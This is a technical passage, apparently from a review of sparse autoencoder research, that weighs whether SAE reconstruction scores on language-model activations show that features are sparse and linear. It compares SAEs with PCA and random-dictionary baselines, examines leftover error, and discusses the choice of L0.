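Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, count such results as support for the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that each activation is a sum of a few feature directions from a large set. They credit SAEs with "decomposing much of the variance of language model hidden states" into such sums. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests a stronger claim, which it describes as an implicit premise of SAE evaluation. The claim is that a high score also shows that the latents match the model's true features, because with so few latents "any misalignment should severely degrade fidelity".

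Other researchers make weaker claims, including Engels and colleagues, who assume in their analysis only that some features are linear and sparse, and allow that the rest of an activation may be dense. Karvonen and colleagues and Heimersheim also draw cautious conclusions from reconstruction scores, as described earlier.

A TopK SAE has 64 active latents per token because its designers chose that number, and it could have 64 on random noise too, so the sparsity in the first premise isn't evidence that features are sparse. Evidence could come from how much better the SAE reconstructs real activations than activations without sparse features, so the argument needs the latter as a baseline.

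### How much 64 latents explain

Outside PC1, Delisle and Tan's SAEs explain only 67% to 89% of the variance with 64 latents. That is still most of the variance, so a weaker form of the first premise holds. Whether 64 latents counts as "few" also depends on how many coordinates the model has. It is an eighth of the 512 coordinates in Pythia-70M, which has the best result, but only one sixty-fourth of those in Llama-3.1-8B.

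Delisle and Tan tested an adaptive PCA baseline as well as the fixed one. At each token, the adaptive version picks the 64 components other than PC1 that have the largest values. The table shows how much content each method leaves unexplained.

| Model | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 33.6% | 21.1% | 11.6% |
| GPT-2 | 54.5% | 36.2% | 14.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 43.9% | 30.4% | 15.1% |
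| Gemma-2-2B | 52.3% | 42.6% | 20.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.2% | 43.5% | 21.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 66.0% | 52.8% | 22.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.3% | 58.5% | 24.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 74.5% | 63.9% | 28.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 59.5% | 47.2% | 31.6% |

Adaptive PCA is the fairer comparison, because choosing directions separately for each token raises explained variance even when the data have no sparse structure. If GPT-2's activations outside PC1 were Gaussian noise spread equally over the other 767 directions, any fixed set of 64 of those directions would explain 8% of the noise's variance. Keeping the 64 values largest in magnitude at each token would explain about 39%.

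The SAEs leave 39% to 67% as much content unexplained as adaptive PCA does. They also have more directions to choose from (3,072 latents in GPT-2, compared with 767 PCA components), but this can't explain the whole advantage. In a separate experiment, GPT-2 SAEs with half as many latents left 17.6% of the content unexplained, about half as much as adaptive PCA did. A learned dictionary evidently fits the activations much better than the directions of highest variance do, but this comparison can't show whether its latents correspond to features.

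### Good scores with the wrong features

*Sanity Checks* tested the stronger version of the argument on artificial data with known features. Each data point is a vector of 100 numbers, formed by adding about 20 active features out of 3,200, each with a random direction. The paper trained four types of SAE with the correct settings of 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. The types were TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones.

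When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features matched a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

In a second, more realistic version, the most common features were active in about one data point in 16 and the rarest in one in 300,000. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%.

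An SAE can miss most features and still score well because explained variance gives common features more weight. With these frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activity. PC1 causes a similar distortion, but through its size rather than its frequency.

TopK's extra features should still have raised its score, since the most common 43% account for almost 99% of the activity. The crowded space is probably why they didn't. With 20 features active in 100 dimensions, dozens of inactive features match the input as well as a typical active one does, so an encoder makes many mistakes even with a good dictionary. The problem may be milder in real models, which have far more dimensions.

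The data are sums of sparse features by design, so this experiment can't test whether a language model's features are sparse. It shows only that high explained variance doesn't guarantee the right latents. Explained variance can still be useful for ranking SAEs. The paper also tested the four types on SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with correlated features, at L0 values of 20 and 100. Ranking these eight SAEs by explained variance gives the same order as ranking them by how closely their latents match the true features, except that two SAEs with explained variances of 0.891 and 0.889 change places.

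#### Random dictionaries on real activations

The true features of a language model are unknown, so for real activations the paper uses baselines that could learn very little about those features. One has decoder directions fixed at random values, and another has a random, fixed encoder. In the third, called soft-frozen, each decoder direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

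The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs trained on 500 million tokens at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents, 160 of them active per token. The editing test swaps latent strengths between two subjects, such as Paris and Tokyo, and checks whether one fact, such as the country, changes while others stay the same.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
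|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 57.0% | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 47.5% | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The random decoder's directions have the same covariance as the activations but are otherwise arbitrary, and they still explain 57% of the variance, so explaining most of the variance is weak evidence for the second premise. The gap between 57% and 85% is stronger evidence.

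*Sanity Checks* overstates its result when it concludes that its baselines match fully trained SAEs. Its headline figures use the best baseline on each test, the random decoder for probing and the soft-frozen decoder for editing. The fully trained SAEs were significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on single-latent probing in 21 and on editing in 20.

The editing results are also uninformative at two of the three layers tested. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.54. The score averages success at changing one fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5.

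The soft-frozen decoder is less random than it sounds. If r is a latent's starting direction, the constraint allows

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

for any unit vector u at right angles to r. A latent can therefore reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with almost any feature. When the paper raised the minimum from 0.8 to 0.95, which reduces 0.6 to 0.31, explained variance fell to 69% and single-latent probing to 0.637. Editing fell only to 0.681. The practical tests thus seem less sensitive than explained variance to how much the dictionary has learned.

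### Whether leftover error shows dense features

One can also argue that whatever SAEs fail to explain must be dense or nonlinear. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found that reconstruction error approaches a nonzero constant as dictionaries grow. According to Engels and colleagues, the paper suggested that activations may contain parts with a denser structure, such as Gaussian noise.

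Engels and colleagues divide the error into three parts:

$$x - \hat{x} = \text{missing features} + \text{dense part} + \text{error added by the SAE}$$

Only the dense part of the error would be evidence against sparse features. To separate the parts, they fit a linear function of the SAE's input x to predict the error. If an SAE ignored some directions, its error would be x's component along them, which a linear function could predict exactly. Error added by the SAE should be harder to predict this way, because the encoder is nonlinear.

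The experiments used SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens, excluding the first 200 positions of each. Linear functions predicted 15% to 72% of the variation in the error vectors, depending on the SAE, and 70% to 95% of the variation in their squared length. In the middle layers, the linear part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew at the same L0, but the nonlinear part stayed nearly constant.

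They infer that the linear part contains many features that larger SAEs would learn, while the nonlinear part is mostly error added by the SAE. If so, the constant in the scaling results reflects SAEs at least as much as language models. To compare the two parts, they trained a new SAE on each. The one trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. Both differences are in the expected direction but small.

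Another experiment fits this interpretation less well. Engels and colleagues kept the decoder fixed and replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best latents. Total FVU fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed. If the nonlinear part came mainly from encoder mistakes, a better encoder should have reduced it.

The linear part doesn't prove that the missing features are sparse either. A dense signal confined to directions that the SAE ignores would be just as easy to predict. Engels and colleagues tested their method by adding known amounts of noise to SAE reconstructions. Its estimates correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 for the dense part and 0.90 for the added error. The method did not work as expected on sums of random directions, so its reliability depends on how closely the test data resemble real activations.

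#### Predicting an activation's length

Engels and colleagues also found that a linear function of x predicts ‖x‖² almost perfectly, which they consider good news for the linear representation hypothesis. Suppose the feature directions yᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors, and feature i has the same strength sᵢ whenever it is active. With a = Σ sᵢyᵢ, summed over all features,

$$a \cdot x = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} s_i^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2$$

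No linear function could do this for Gaussian noise centred on zero, because x and −x have the same length. But activations usually have a nonzero mean μ. If x = μ + n, where n is noise, then

$$\lVert x\rVert^2 = \lVert \mu\rVert^2 + 2\mu \cdot n + \lVert n\rVert^2$$

The middle term is linear in x and can account for most of the variation when μ is long. The length of x would then be easy to predict without any sparse features, so the test provides weak evidence when a model has large constant offsets.

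#### Dictionary size and training

Small dictionaries are another possible cause of the leftover error. Delisle and Tan's audit of released SAEs includes several pairs for Gemma-2-9B in which one dictionary is eight times as large as the other.

| Layer | Latents | L0 | Content unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 16,384 | 58 | 27.4% |
| 9 | 131,072 | 49 | 18.0% |
| 21 | 16,384 | 127 | 28.2% |
| 21 | 131,072 | 110 | 22.7% |
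| 35 | 16,384 | 61 | 30.8% |
| 35 | 131,072 | 51 | 23.2% |

The larger dictionary reduces the unexplained content by a fifth to a third, even with fewer active latents. In GPT-2, doubling the size of Delisle and Tan's dictionary lowered the unexplained content from 14.9% to 13.1%.

Undertraining may also contribute, because Delisle and Tan trained on only 5 million distinct tokens, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The fully trained Gemma-2-2B SAE in *Sanity Checks* was trained on 100 times as many tokens and had eight times as many latents, with two and a half times as many active. It still left 14.8% of the total variance unexplained, and probably a larger share of the variance due to content.

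The third of the content error in Qwen-2.5-7B that PC1 bypass removed can't be evidence of dense or nonlinear features either.

Leftover error is therefore poor evidence about the form of a model's features, and a direct search is more convincing. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work by Engels and others that found circular representations in Mistral and Llama models. A single direction can't represent a circle, which needs at least two dimensions.

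### What L0 measures

SAEs with the same L0 can differ in their capacity to represent content, because some of their active latents are aligned with PC1. On outlier tokens, about 63 of the 64 active latents are aligned. Outliers are rare, so the SAEs for GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B still average about 60 other active latents per token. The average is only about 36 for Qwen-2.5-7B, where aligned latents are also active on many ordinary tokens. Aligned latents carry some content too, so 36 understates the SAE's capacity.

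Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, question the assumption that a lower L0 is better as long as reconstruction stays good. An SAE with too few active latents can reduce its error by mixing features that often occur together. Suppose feature A is active, feature B accompanies it with probability q, and the SAE can use only one latent. Both features have strength 1 and perpendicular directions. If the latent reconstructs A plus c times B, the expected squared error is

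$$q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2$$

which is smallest when c = q. With q = 0.8, a latent for A alone has an expected error of 0.8, while the best mixture has an error of 0.16. Training will therefore prefer the mixture, although it represents neither feature correctly.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso confirmed this on artificial data with 50 features, of which about 11 were active at a time. With an L0 of 11, the SAE found the true features. With an L0 of 5, the trained SAE mixed them and had an MSE of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features had an MSE of 4.88. Choosing the SAE with the lower MSE would therefore reject the correct dictionary. An L0 that was too high also mixed features, but many latents stayed correct.

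They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B at many values of L0. On a benchmark of more than 100 tasks, classifiers that used a few latents did best when the SAE's L0 was around 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, and the paper concludes that most public SAEs are too sparse.

An optimal L0 of 200 doesn't mean that the model uses 200 features per token. JumpReLU SAEs also did well at much higher L0s, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that at an L0 of 750 some latents fire too often and others too rarely. The features in their artificial data are also perpendicular and fewer than the dimensions, whereas language models probably represent more features than they have dimensions. Still, the results make it harder to infer that features are sparse from good reconstruction at a low L0, because the latents may be mixtures of features.

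### Reconstruction and practical tests

According to Delisle and Tan's summary, SAEBench found that SAEs that reconstruct better at the same sparsity aren't reliably better at detecting concepts, separating them or explaining latents in words. Truer features should help with these practical tests, so the result suggests that better reconstruction doesn't necessarily mean truer features.

Flaws in the tests may partly explain these results. Delisle and Tan report that Chanin, in a 2026 critique, found noise in several benchmark measures and cases where a measure failed to track the recovery of known features. An SAE that found more true features would not score higher on a test that can't detect them. The same objection applies to *Sanity Checks*, since a random baseline can match a trained SAE on a test either because the SAE has learned little or because the test is poor.

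### Claims after correcting for outliers

Removing PC1 from the scores affects some of these claims much more than others.

| Claim | Effect of the correction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 64 latents capture nearly all of an activation | Overturned | They miss 11% to 33% of the content |
| Activations are close to sums of a few directions | Weakened | 64 latents still explain 67% to 89% of the content |
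| Leftover error reflects dense or nonlinear features | Weakened in Qwen-2.5-7B | A third of the error disappears when PC1 is removed before training |
| SAEs fit activations better than PCA | Untouched | The comparison already excludes PC1 |
| A good score can hide wrong features | Untouched | The artificial data have no outlier tokens |
| A low L0 mixes features | Untouched in artificial data | The same reason |
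| Much of the error is linearly predictable | Probably untouched | The tests leave out the first 200 positions |
| Some latents are dense | Mostly untouched | The evidence rests on firing rates, not explained variance |

The entry for linearly predictable error is tentative because Engels and colleagues do not report PC1's share of the variance. In Delisle and Tan's audit, PC1 still accounted for at least 36% of the variance in the middle of Gemma-2-9B after they removed special tokens. That figure comes from 128-token passages and may be lower at later positions.

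The published scores are not enough to make the correction for the random baselines on real activations, because *Sanity Checks* reports total explained variance but not PC1's share of the variance. In the middle of Gemma-2-2B, with passages of up to 512 tokens, Delisle and Tan measured a share of 71% with special tokens and 12% without them. If the fully trained SAE reconstructs PC1 exactly, its score of 85% means it explains about 49% of the content if PC1's share is 71%, and 83% if the share is 12%. The correction could also change the gap between trained and random dictionaries, because a random dictionary may reconstruct PC1 much worse. Settling this would require content FVU for both kinds of SAE, calculated on the same tokens.
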